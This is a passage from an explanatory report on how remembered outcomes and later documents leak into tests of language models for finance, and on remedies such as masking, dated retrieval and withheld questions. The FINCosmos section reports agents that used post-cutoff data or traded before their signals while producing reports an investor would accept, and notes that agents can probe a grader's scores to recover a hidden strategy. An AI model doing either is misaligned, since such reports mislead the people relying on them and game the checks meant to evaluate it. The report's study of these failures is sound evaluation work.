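More than 98% of the models' reasoning texts did not mention anything after January 2023, yet the gap remained. The three models with extra training in reasoning referred to later events least often and had the largest gaps. Checking a model's reasoning for references to later events will therefore catch only the most obvious leaks.

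Business questions were an exception, because there the instruction closed 91% of the gap. The remaining 0.010 was about the size of the difference in difficulty for people. This is encouraging for company research, but the result probably rests on fewer than a hundred questions, since the test covered six subjects.

The instruction also had more effect here than in FinDendro, perhaps because of the answer format. A model can hold back by moving a probability toward 50%, but it doesn't have that option when it must pick one of four values.

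### Changing the date on the same data

Knowing an outcome matters only if it changes the model's judgment. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested this by keeping the economic data the same and changing the date. Each of 15 models received monthly snapshots of the US economy from 2005 to 2026, containing only what official sources had published by then. The model had to produce eight short investment hypotheses, each with a direction. Jia used four versions of every snapshot:

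- the true date, with surrounding context that also helps to identify the period
- the true date alone, without that context
- no date and no context
- a false date, 66 months from the true one

Jia then compared how often a model was bearish, meaning that it expected the market to fall, in 11 crisis months (such as those after September 2008) and in 36 calm ones:

gap = bearish share in crisis months − bearish share in calm months

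The date trigger is the part of this gap that appears only when the model sees the date:

date trigger = gap with the date alone − gap with no date

Suppose a model that sees the date is bearish in 70% of its crisis hypotheses and 30% of its calm ones. When it doesn't see the date, the figures are 45% and 35%. The gap between crisis and calm is 40 points with the date and 10 points without it, so the date trigger is the difference, 30 points.

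The false dates show whether a remembered crisis moves to data where it doesn't belong. A shift of 66 months could label the data for September 2008 as March 2014. Jia sorts the same set of answers into crisis and calm months twice, once by the false date and once by the true one:

transplanted memory = gap sorted by the false date − gap sorted by the true date

If a model relies on the data, its answers will follow the true date, and this number will be negative or near zero. A large positive number means its answers follow the label.

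| Model | Date trigger, points | Transplanted memory, points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 |

Both effects were statistically significant in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. Neither was significant in any of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the trigger. A small 2026 Qwen model showed both effects while a 2025 Qwen model of similar size showed neither, so size was not the cause.

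A model that becomes bearish on seeing the date may be using facts that were public by then, so the date trigger doesn't measure only cheating. An analyst at the end of September 2008, for example, would have known that the bank Lehman Brothers had just failed, even if the month's economic statistics didn't show it. The transplant result is more troubling, because a crisis label changed how the model read data from a different period. Neither measure shows that the model remembers a particular outcome, and Jia describes the effect more broadly as knowledge of the period.

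Removing the date may not be enough. For GPT-5.4-mini, the surrounding context accounted for 57% of the total effect. An evaluator who compared only the full version with the fully stripped one would have attributed the whole effect to the date.

The test is cheap, at $19 to $30 for a mid-priced model and at least $115 for GPT-5.5. But it has to run on the same setup as the final evaluation. When Jia ran one Qwen model with its parameters stored at higher numerical precision, the date trigger fell from 19.3 points to 5.6 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

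### Stated and measured cutoffs

An evaluator who wants cases from after a model's cutoff first has to know when that cutoff is. To measure it, Jia asked each model 20 times which way the market went in a given month, giving it no data and letting it decline to answer. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model named a direction in more than 10% of its attempts. Jia reports a cutoff only if the named directions were right more often than chance, which excluded three small models.

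The other 12 models had measured cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025, and developers had also stated a cutoff for seven of them. For five of the seven, the measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the stated one. GPT-5.5, for example, had a measured cutoff of June 2025 and a stated cutoff of December 2025. One model's measured cutoff matched its stated date, and GPT-5.4-mini's was a month later than stated.

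Measured cutoff dates probably tend to be early, because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains little about the last months it covers. A model's failure to recall an event is weak evidence that it never learned about it, so an evaluator should start the test period some time after the later of the two dates.

### When Llama's knowledge ends

FinDendro seems to contradict HindsightBench about Meta's models. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Jia found that the recall of Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model with the same stated cutoff, ended exactly at that cutoff.

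Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B with the kind of question that Jia later adapted, so the difference between the two versions is not the explanation. They added the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down", leaving out "unknown". The total was substantial for questions about periods through 2023 and practically zero for all 7,806 questions about 2024.

| What the researchers recorded | Model | Last period |
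|---|---|---|
| Picks the exact value from four close ones | Llama-3.3-70B | Second quarter of 2021 |
| Claims to know the value | Llama-3.3-70B | First quarter of 2023 |
| Names a direction instead of "unknown" | Llama-3.3-70B | End of 2023 |
| Names a direction instead of "unknown" | Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 |

FinDendro measures whether a model's answer is correct, while the direction questions measure whether the model will answer at all. Llama often named a direction even though its answers carried little information about the outcome. In Jia's test, Llama 3.1 70B named the right direction in only 68% of months, and a model that always said "up" might come close to that, since the market rises in most months. In Gao and colleagues' data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's lean toward "up" predicted a next-day return only 0.13 percentage points higher, about 3% of a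 standard deviation.

FinDendro's boundary also depends on a convention. It is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above this level:

chance + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − chance)

For a model that scored 87% on 2015–2020, the level is 27% + ½ × 60%, or 57%. If its accuracy declined slowly, the model could be past its boundary and still pick the right value more than half the time. Llama's accuracy instead fell to about chance. But when Qian and colleagues changed the half in their rules to a third, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six quarters.

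The two results are therefore compatible. Llama was probably trained on text from as late as December 2023 but retained few exact figures from the last two and a half years of that text. Qian and colleagues point out that the stated cutoff excludes ten quarters in which the model's accuracy was already near chance. Using those quarters for a diligence test would be risky, though, because a model that can't distinguish an exchange rate of 149.6 from 147 may well have learned that a retailer went bankrupt. An evaluator should measure where the model's knowledge ends using outcomes like those in the test, such as bankruptcies and failed mergers, which neither instrument covers.

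### Whether recall reaches the forecast

Gao and colleagues also tested whether recall improves a model's forecasts. Llama read 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 and rated each one good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Separately, the researchers measured recall for the same company and day, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted this equation, along with adjustments for each company and date:

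next-day return = a × rating + b × recall + c × (rating × recall)

If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better where the model remembers more. The estimates were 0.141 for a and 0.162 for c. One step up in the rating therefore predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model had no recall and 0.30 points higher when it had complete recall.

A positive c fits a leak, but it could have another cause. Models recall days that received heavy coverage, and recall peaked in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. Headlines may move prices more on such days, which would also make c positive. For 2024, c was not statistically significant, as expected if a leak were the cause. But recall was almost zero for every company that year, which left hardly any variation for estimating c.

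### Results before and after the cutoff

The test that needs the most resources compares a system's results from before and after its training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for five trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents traded large, mostly technology US stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, which GPT-4o's training data covered, and in the second half of 2024, after its cutoff. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second.

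Every agent's total return fell by between 50% and 72% in 2024, and its Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by how much returns vary) fell by between 51% and 62%. The paper describes the returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero", but they were still between 28% and 50% of their previous level.

The researchers also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random one. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent whose prediction stayed the same may have relied on memory, but it may also tend to predict "buy" regardless of its inputs, or the change may not have justified a different prediction. The study doesn't report how often a human analyst would have changed their prediction.

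Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on five technology stocks and included trading rules that have no memory of events at all. Benhenda measures alpha, the return minus what an investor would have earned by buying the same stocks and holding them, and then:

alpha decay = alpha in late 2024 − alpha in mid-2021

| Strategy | Alpha in 2021, points | Alpha in 2024, points | Alpha decay |
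|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| Large model with a January 2020 cutoff | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | 9.9 |

The ordinary language models' alpha fell by 15 to 22 points, but alpha also fell by 10 points for random trades and rose by 10 for a moving-average rule. Neither of these uses any memory of 2021, so market differences alone can move a strategy's alpha by 10 points. Two periods with the same overall return may still differ in which stocks lead and how much prices swing. Alpha hardly changed for the model with a 2020 cutoff, which favors memory as the explanation for the other models' declines. The evidence comes from five stocks in two half-years, and Benhenda calls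 the study a proof of concept.

DeepSeek 3.2's fall is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because sources disagree about the model's training cutoff. Benhenda gives a cutoff of July 2024 and so treats the second half of 2024 as outside its training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* puts the cutoff of an experimental version around the end of 2024. Qian and colleagues found no published date for DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured knowledge into the third quarter of 2024. The model's training data may therefore have covered part of the period in which it did so badly.

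A system can also perform better after its training cutoff even if it recalled outcomes from before it. In Gao and colleagues' main test, a one-step increase in Llama's rating predicted a return 0.21 points higher in 2012–2023, before any adjustment for recall, and 0.44 points higher in 2024. Comparing only those two results would have shown no sign of recall, even though the same model expressed certainty that Kodak had gone up.

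Asking two models with different training cutoffs the same questions avoids the problem, because the market is the same for both. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with questions from the last quarter of 2024, whose outcomes they treated as known to DeepSeek but not to GPT-5.1. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions new to both. This comparison is better evidence of leakage than a fall in profits, but it also depends on getting DeepSeek's cutoff right.

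Any comparison also needs enough cases from after the model's training cutoff. Suppose a model judges 70% of past loans correctly but would judge only 60% correctly if it had no memory of the outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an evaluator needs about 170 new loans with known results. With 50, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the test could easily miss the difference.

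## Designing the test so that the outcome cannot leak

An evaluator who finds that a model remembers past outcomes can change the case, the model or its tools. In the earlier example of the loan to the retailer, suppose the as-of date is April 2021 and the model was trained on text up to 2025. The evaluator could remove the retailer's name, invent a retailer, use a model whose training text stops in 2021, block documents from after April 2021, or switch to a loan that a bank made last month. All of these help, but only switching to the recent loan keeps the bankruptcy out of the memo without weakening the test in some other way.

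### Masking names and dates

Masking replaces names, and often dates and other details, with placeholders so that the text doesn't prompt the model to recall a particular company. Glasserman and Lin (2023) tried this on news headlines in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They replaced each company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether the headline was good or bad for the share price. A simulated fund then bought the shares on good news and bet against them on bad news, holding each position for one day. The table gives the average daily return in basis points.

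| Headlines | Period | With names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Thomson Reuters | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 |

If GPT-3.5 had profited from remembering price moves, masking company names should have lowered the returns before the cutoff, but it raised them. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the headline. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan with the name shown and good news with the name hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6%, but the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have remembered the collapse,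 which would have made its one-day forecast worse. A model may therefore still be drawing on leaked outcomes even if it scores lower with names than without them.

The masked headline also still mentioned Pfizer and the price, which is enough for anyone who remembers the deal to identify it. More thorough masking is possible. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. In the simpler method, a program tags and replaces names, places, dates and numbers, but GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.88% of the transcripts. In the other, one language model masks the text and a second tries to identify the company. If the second model succeeds, the first paraphrases the text and the second tries again, for up to three rounds. This reduced identification to 9.04%.

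A seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile reports that this kind of repeated masking worked better on more than 500,000 news articles, where models identified the masked company no more often than chance. The speaker, William Mullins, calls the method "entity neutering". Earnings calls are much longer than most articles and so contain more clues. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably recognize more companies.

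*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from other texts, which keeps the text readable but could give the model false facts to reason from. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), which has a model score analysts' reports, also masks every statement about the analyst's target price, because the report would otherwise contain the answer. A due diligence test would leak the answer in the same way if a file included the investment committee's decision.

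Masking is much weaker if the model can search the web. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how agents re-identify anonymized text, cites evidence that models can link anonymized records to real people during ordinary analysis without being told to. An agent that wants industry data for the masked retailer might search for a distinctive phrase from its annual report and find the company's name and its bankruptcy.

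### Recognizing a company from its figures

Figures can identify a company too. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built KTD-FIN, a trading test on 300 large Chinese stocks. A program replaces every ticker and date with an alias, both in the instructions and in the output of the agent's tools. The agent sees only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

With the tickers visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash justified one purchase by calling the company a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from price data. When aliases replaced the tickers, it cited only measures such as recent returns and volatility. Masking hardly changed its results, though. In the setting closest to real use, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% with both masked.

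Zhu and colleagues then gave ten models the masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date and asked them to identify the stock. The best model was right 3.0% of the time with one guess, and the best result with five guesses was 10.2%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Five random guesses among 300 stocks would succeed 1.7% of the time, so the best five-guess result was about six times better than chance, but it was still wrong about 90% of the time.

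This is reassuring for price data but is little evidence about accounts, where a revenue figure given to the nearest thousand dollars may match only one company. To hide the company's identity, an evaluator can multiply all the money amounts in a case by the same secret number. If the retailer has revenue of $842.6 million and stock of $131.4 million, multiplying by 1.37 gives $1,154.4 million and $180.0 million, and stock is still 15.6% of revenue. Scaling hides only the company's true size from the model. Several years of growth rates and margins may be as distinctive as the original figures, so the evaluator should run an identification test like KTD-FIN's on the scaled accounts.

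*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) combined masking with a split at each model's training cutoff. Trading agents decided whether to buy or bet against large US companies shortly before 598 scheduled earnings announcements. They made each decision twice, once with the company's name and once without it. The masked version rescaled share prices to start at 100 and gave insiders' trades as multiples of a normal day's trading. A search of 4,830 masked prompts found no name, ticker, year or date. This rules out careless masking, but the agents could still have recognized companies from context.

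An agent based on Gemini made the largest gain in the study, 32.6 basis points per announcement, when it saw names and the announcements came before its cutoff. When it saw names but the announcements came after the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points. The difference is consistent with a leak, but part of the gain may be luck because it was the best result among many combinations of agent, model and period.

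### What masking destroys

Diligence depends on knowing the company and its industry. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be sensible cost control at a profitable technology company, and after masking, the two announcements read the same.

To measure how much predictive signal masking removes, the study used 2,488 earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, when the model could not have remembered what followed. The model estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company's credit within a year. When it read the original transcripts, companies with an estimate one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The figure was 4.7 points after simple masking and 4.9 after repeated masking and paraphrasing. Simple masking removed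 about a quarter of the signal, and two thirds of the companies were still recognizable.

Masking could remove less useful information in a diligence test than simple masking does, because simple masking also removes numbers, which an evaluator would normally keep. It could remove more if the company is unusual. For example, to hide the identity of the only maker of a particular machine, the evaluator has to hide what the machine does, and then the model can't use what it knows about who buys such machines.

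A drop in the score after masking can thus mean that masking stopped a leak or that it removed useful information. Testing both versions on cases from before and after the cutoff helps to separate the two:

leak = (named − masked, before the cutoff) − (named − masked, after the cutoff)

Suppose a model judges 74% of loans from before its training cutoff correctly when it sees the borrowers' names, and 62% when the names are masked. For loans from after the cutoff, the figures are 66% and 59%. Masking lowers accuracy by 12 points before the cutoff and 7 points after it. The model can't have remembered outcomes from after the cutoff, so the estimated leak is the 5-point difference. This assumes that masking removes the same amount of other useful information in both periods.

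The same calculation on Glasserman and Lin's returns gives −11.1 basis points for the web headlines and +3.1 for Thomson Reuters. The first estimate suggests that names hurt more when GPT-3.5 could remember the outcome, and the second suggests that they hurt less. With only 314 trading days after the cutoff, neither is precise enough to show whether anything leaked.

### Invented and confidential companies

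If the company is invented, the model has no outcome to remember. The documents can keep the company's name and industry, so the model can use its general knowledge, and the test writer can choose the facts. But without a real outcome to score against, the test can only compare the model's judgment with an expert's.

The model may also recognize the real deal behind a fictional case if the author copied it too closely. For example, a model that connects Harvey's fictional security company with Wiz could look first for the problems the press reported in Google's purchase. Changing the industry, the order of events and the proportions between the main figures makes this less likely. The author can then ask several models which real deal the case resembles, and rewrite the case if they agree on the right one.

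A test case about an invented company still leaks what happened to the economy if it is set in a real year. Suppose the case is about a fictional gym chain in January 2020. The chain isn't in the model's training data, but the government-ordered gym closures two months later are, and a memo that warns about temporary closures will look perceptive. Jia's experiments, which changed only the date on economic data, suggest that recent models do react to such cues. Setting the case after the model's training cutoff avoids this leak.

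Confidential deals, such as those behind DeepFinance, are more realistic, and their outcomes may never become public. Many eventually do, however, for example when a buyer resells the company or a lender reports a loss. The evaluator should search for press coverage of each deal before assuming its outcome is secret.

### Models trained only on older text

A developer can train a model using only text from before the as-of date. ChronoGPT, DatedGPT and TiMaGPT are families of such models, with versions for different cutoffs. A version trained on text up to 2020 can't contain information about a 2023 bankruptcy, however the evaluator words the question, so the evaluator can leave all names and dates in the documents. The main risk is wrongly dated training text. For example, a web page dated 2015 but edited in 2019 can introduce later facts into a model with a 2015 cutoff.

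These models are small compared with those that firms use for diligence. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, give two reasons why a large model of this kind is unlikely. Training a leading model just for backtests would probably cost too much, and there may not be enough older text, because much of what such models learn from is recent.

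A small model's result, even if free of leakage, therefore doesn't validate the large model that a bank wants to use. If the small model rejects the loan less reliably, that could be because its training data doesn't include the bankruptcy or because it is worse at interpreting accounts. The small model is more useful for checking whether the task can be done without knowing the outcome. If a small model with a 2020 cutoff also flags that the retailer's stock is growing faster than its sales, the large model didn't need a leak to flag it.

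### Adjusting the model's probabilities

Merchant and Levy propose a cheaper way to make a large model act as if it had not learned something. A language model writes by giving a score to every possible next token and converting the scores into probabilities. Their method changes the scores with the help of two small models. The developer trains one on the material to forget, such as news of a merger, and the other on material to keep:

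adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment is equivalent to multiplying the large model's probability for each token by (keep ÷ forget)^α and then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the question is which chip company Intel might buy in 2015, and only two answers are possible. Intel bought Altera that year. The probabilities below are invented.

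| | Altera | Xilinx |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 80% | 20% |
| "Forget" model, which has learned of the deal | 90% | 10% |
| "Keep" model, which has not | 50% | 50% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 31% | 69% |
| Adjusted, α = 2 | 5% | 95% |

With α = 1, Altera's figure is 0.80 × 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44 and Xilinx's is 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ 0.10 = 1.00, which rescale to 31% and 69%. The adjustment removes the memory, but it also pushes Altera below the 50% that a model without the memory would give. With α = 2, the model almost rules out the right answer. A model adjusted this strongly couldn't name Altera, even though an analyst in 2014 might have had good reasons to do so.

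A second version of the method finds the k tokens with the highest probability under the "forget" model relative to the "keep" model, and stops the large model from generating them.

Merchant and Levy tested both versions on Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, and two small models with 4 billion each. From 294 large US mergers, they kept the 41 that the large model remembered and the small one mostly didn't. They split these into two sets and trained the small models to forget one and keep the other. When asked to suggest companies that the buyer might acquire the next year, the adjusted model named the real target significantly less often. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.94 to 77.58 with the first version at α = 2, and to 75.09 with the second at k = 250.

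The method reduces general ability only slightly, at least at these settings. But the developer has to know what the model should forget. Forgetting 20 named mergers is much easier than forgetting everything that happened after April 2021, including the facts that only hint at the retailer's failure. The choice of deals also favored the method, which works less well when the small models have already learned the outcome. Merchant and Levy also found it sensitive to format. If the small models predict a ticker symbol where the large one starts a sentence, the correction can be mostly noise. An evaluator also needs the large model's score for every token, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

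*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) also describes a method meant to weaken the model's memory of outcomes while it is writing. With either method, a model that no longer names the target may still be cautious about the deal because it remembers the outcome. The evaluator should therefore check for changes in the memo's judgments as well as its facts.

### Blocking later documents

A model with no memory of the bankruptcy could still learn of it through a search tool. Dated retrieval prevents this by giving the agent a fixed collection of dated documents and letting its tools return only those public by the as-of date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), the benchmark Wang's test runs on, replays every headline at the minute it was published.

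The search tool has to date each document by when it was published. Suppose the retailer ends its quarter on March 31 and publishes the results on May 8. A tool that dates accounts by the end of the quarter would show those results to an analyst working on April 15, more than three weeks too early.

Closed collections are safe but artificial, because the evaluator has already done some of the searching. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the web open and checks afterwards whether the agent respected a cutoff date. A simulated investor asks for a backtest of a trading strategy but reveals the strategy's details only when asked. The agent is given the cutoff date but no data, so it has to find prices and company accounts, build the backtest and submit its files. Programs then check the files, and a single row of data dated after the cutoff fails the whole session. Trades must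 also come later than the signals that prompted them, and company figures must have been public when the strategy used them.

Four agents each made three attempts at ten tasks.

| Agent | Sessions with all data inside the cutoff, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 9 |

Only 55 of the 120 sessions passed this check, but the other 65 didn't necessarily use later data. An agent that delivers nothing checkable also scores zero, and a model without tools failed all 30 of its sessions. About 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit, so many sessions probably failed because the agent hadn't finished. Leakage is clearer in the 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor. In 15 of them, the agent used data from after the cutoff or made trades before their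 signals. An investor who judged by the report alone would have accepted all 15.

No session passed all 15 of the benchmark's essential checks. Nearly every session failed the same two, so those two couldn't distinguish between the agents, but none of the agents delivered trades that reproduced its reported returns either.

### Restated figures and revised pages

Cao and colleagues warn that "the Web keeps revising itself", and checking the dates of rows can't catch every revision. Suppose the retailer reported a profit of $50 million for 2020 and corrected it to $20 million in 2023, after finding errors in its accounts. Many databases would now show only the $20 million, in a row labeled December 2020. An agent that downloads that row for a decision in April 2021 would pass the date check, although nobody outside the company could have known the figure until 2023.

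A web page can reveal later events when its publisher updates an old article without changing the date. Price histories can do the same if a data provider has adjusted them for later stock splits, and so can lists of companies. A test that draws its retailers from today's members of a stock index leaves out those that have since gone bankrupt, which makes lending look safer than it was. Few of these problems get consistent attention. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies of trading agents and found that 50 reported splitting their data chronologically and 48 reported controlling for companies that had disappeared.

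To keep the outcome from leaking, the evaluator can use sources as people could read them at the time. Jia took economic data from ALFRED, an archive that keeps each figure as officials first published it. For companies, the evaluator can use the original filing instead of a database, and archived copies of web pages instead of the current ones. This takes more work, and some pages have no archived copy.

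None of this changes what the model memorized in training. FinCosmos is less exposed to this problem than most backtests because it grades whether the agent built the requested strategy correctly, not how much the strategy earned. A diligence test that asks for a recommendation needs both dated retrieval and a remedy for memorized outcomes.

### Cases after the cutoff and live tests

Cases from after the model's cutoff need no masking and no changes to the model, but it is difficult to find enough of them. The last section's example needed about 170 new loans with known results to detect a 10-point difference. A bank that makes 40 suitable loans a year would need more than four years to collect them, plus the time for borrowers to repay or default, and by then it would be using a different model.

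Each new model also makes older cases unusable. Zhu and colleagues point this out about DeepFund, which tests each model only on dates after its own cutoff. The models therefore face different markets, and their scores aren't comparable. A shared test has to start after the latest of the models' cutoffs. Only one of the ten periods in KTD-FIN's detailed tests came entirely after Step-3.5-Flash's cutoff. Wang's announcements from July 2026 onward were new to all five models, but they covered only a few months.

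In a live test, the model decides before anyone knows the outcome, so the outcome can't leak from its training or its tools. The evaluator should list the cases in advance, fix the model version and instructions, and store every answer with a timestamp. Otherwise, someone could later drop the cases where the model did poorly. If a run crashes and the evaluator repeats it a month later with web search, the outcome may be known by then and the model could find it.

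When a model is tested on current cases, the evaluator has to wait to score it against outcomes, but can compare its judgment with experts' immediately if the experts write their memos on the same documents in the same week. Neither the model nor the experts know what will happen. This is probably the best design for most diligence tests. It requires confidential access to current deals, or public companies that have just published accounts, and it takes as much expert time as any other answer key.

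### Leaked questions and answer keys

A model can also learn the test itself. If an author publishes the questions and answers, later models may train on them and repeat the expected answers without doing the analysis. This leak is separate from memory of the outcome and affects invented companies as much as real ones. Even a live case, which is safe on the day of the test, is no longer safe once its answer key is online.

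The usual protection is a set of questions that the author never publishes, such as the 450 private questions behind Vals AI's scores. If the author also publishes some questions, chosen at random, comparing a model's scores on the two sets tests for leakage. A model that scores 80% on the public questions and 68% on the withheld ones has probably seen the public answers, provided both sets are large. Errors in a published answer key can also reveal leakage. A model that opens Simon Property Group's June report and still answers with the March figures in Samaya's faulty key has probably seen that key.

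Withheld questions can leak gradually. A model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive the questions, so the author needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them. Repeated attempts reveal something as well. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on 150 withheld questions, and each version would get 70% right on average. The margin of luck on one attempt, its standard error, is:

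√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 150) = 3.7 points

If the 20 versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 77% by luck alone. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but the author should still limit the number of attempts and report the first result.

FinCosmos can replace its tasks instead of hiding them. A program assembles each strategy from six components, such as how to pick stocks and when to sell. These components allow about 3.8 million combinations, not counting different numerical settings. The public leaderboard uses ten fixed tasks. If those leak, the program can generate ten more, and nobody has to write new answers because the delivered work is checked by software.

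Cao and colleagues also gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and let it try each of the ten fixed tasks until it passed. After each session it received its scores, without any explanation that could reveal the investor's strategy. It passed none of the tasks on the first attempt but eventually passed all ten, after 12 to 132 sessions per task. Cao and colleagues present this as learning from feedback, and some of it was, since the agent learned to hand over a log of its trades. But an agent can also vary one setting at a time and watch the score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that scores can reveal the hidden strategy over many attempts, and recommend that leaderboard results come from agents that can't change between sessions. Testing the trained agent on ten new strategies would show how much of its skill carries over.

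Outsiders can't check a withheld test set for errors, so the author can have an independent auditor check it, and publish each set after replacing it.

### Matching the remedy to the leak

| Remedy | Leak it closes | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Memories that a name or date would prompt | Recognition from context, figures or a web search |
| Invented company | Memory of the company's own fate | Memory of the period, or of a real deal that the case resembles |
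| Confidential deal | Memory of an outcome that nobody published | Later press coverage, and memory of the period |
| Model trained on older text | Memory of anything after its cutoff | Wrongly dated training text, and whatever the larger model in use remembers |
| Adjusted probabilities | Recall of the outcomes chosen for forgetting | Outcomes that nobody listed, and their effect on the model's judgment |
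| Dated retrieval | Later documents that a tool could find | The model's memory, restated figures and revised pages |
| Cases after the cutoff | Memory of the outcome from training | Later documents, if the search tool is open, and a cutoff later than the evaluator thinks |
| Live test | Memory of the outcome and later documents | Runs that someone repeats after the outcome is known |
| Withheld questions | Training on published answers | Questions that a developer keeps, and repeated attempts |
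| Newly generated tasks | Memorized answers to earlier tasks | Hints from feedback when an agent repeats a task |

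## Scoring judgments against what happened later

An outcome can serve as the answer key if it can't leak into the test. A borrower repays or defaults and a company fails or survives, so experts don't have to agree beforehand on what a good answer looks like. A fluent memo can't change the result, which is what the investor ultimately cares about. But each outcome is very weak evidence of how good the earlier judgment was.

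### What one loan reveals

Suppose 5% of the loans that a careful lender approves end in default, and 15% of those that a careless lender approves. A bank has hired one of the two and thinks each equally likely. If the first loan is repaid, the chance that the bank has the careful lender becomes:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

The bank has learned almost nothing from one repaid loan. A default would have been more informative, but it would still have left a 25% chance that the bank was blaming the careful lender. The bank would need to see 20 repaid loans in a row to be 90% sure that the lender is the careful one.

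### How many decisions a test needs

To tell a judge who is right 55% of the time from a coin, an evaluator has to choose two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of mistaking a coin for a skilled judge (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting real skill (the power). The number of decisions needed is then:

(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² = about 780

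| True accuracy | Decisions needed | Years, at 20 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 39 |
| 60% | 190 | 10 |
| 70% | 47 | 2 |

The formula assumes independent decisions, but one recession can ruin many loans at once. If being right about one loan has a correlation of only 0.05 with being right about any other, 500 loans carry as much information as:

500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05) = 19 independent ones

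A bank that tested a model on 500 loans from January 2020 would mostly learn how the model's general optimism suited the pandemic.

Trading produces a return every day, but that helps less than it seems to. The t-statistic measures how far a result is from zero compared with its margin of luck, and researchers usually want at least 2. For a trading strategy, it is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. If the yearly return above cash is half its volatility, the ratio is 0.5:

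0.5 × √16 = 2

So the strategy needs about 16 years. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) gives about 11 years for a ratio of 0.6. Both figures understate the time needed, because 2 is only the expected value and the strategy would fall short of it about half the time. An 80% chance of passing at a ratio of 0.5 takes about 31 years.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A probability forecast contains more information than a yes-or-no forecast, and the Brier score (lower is better) uses that extra information. In this example, three analysts estimate the chance that each of four borrowers will default.

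| Borrower | What happened | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | Repaid | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | Repaid | 20% | 25% | 90% |
| 4 | Defaulted | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

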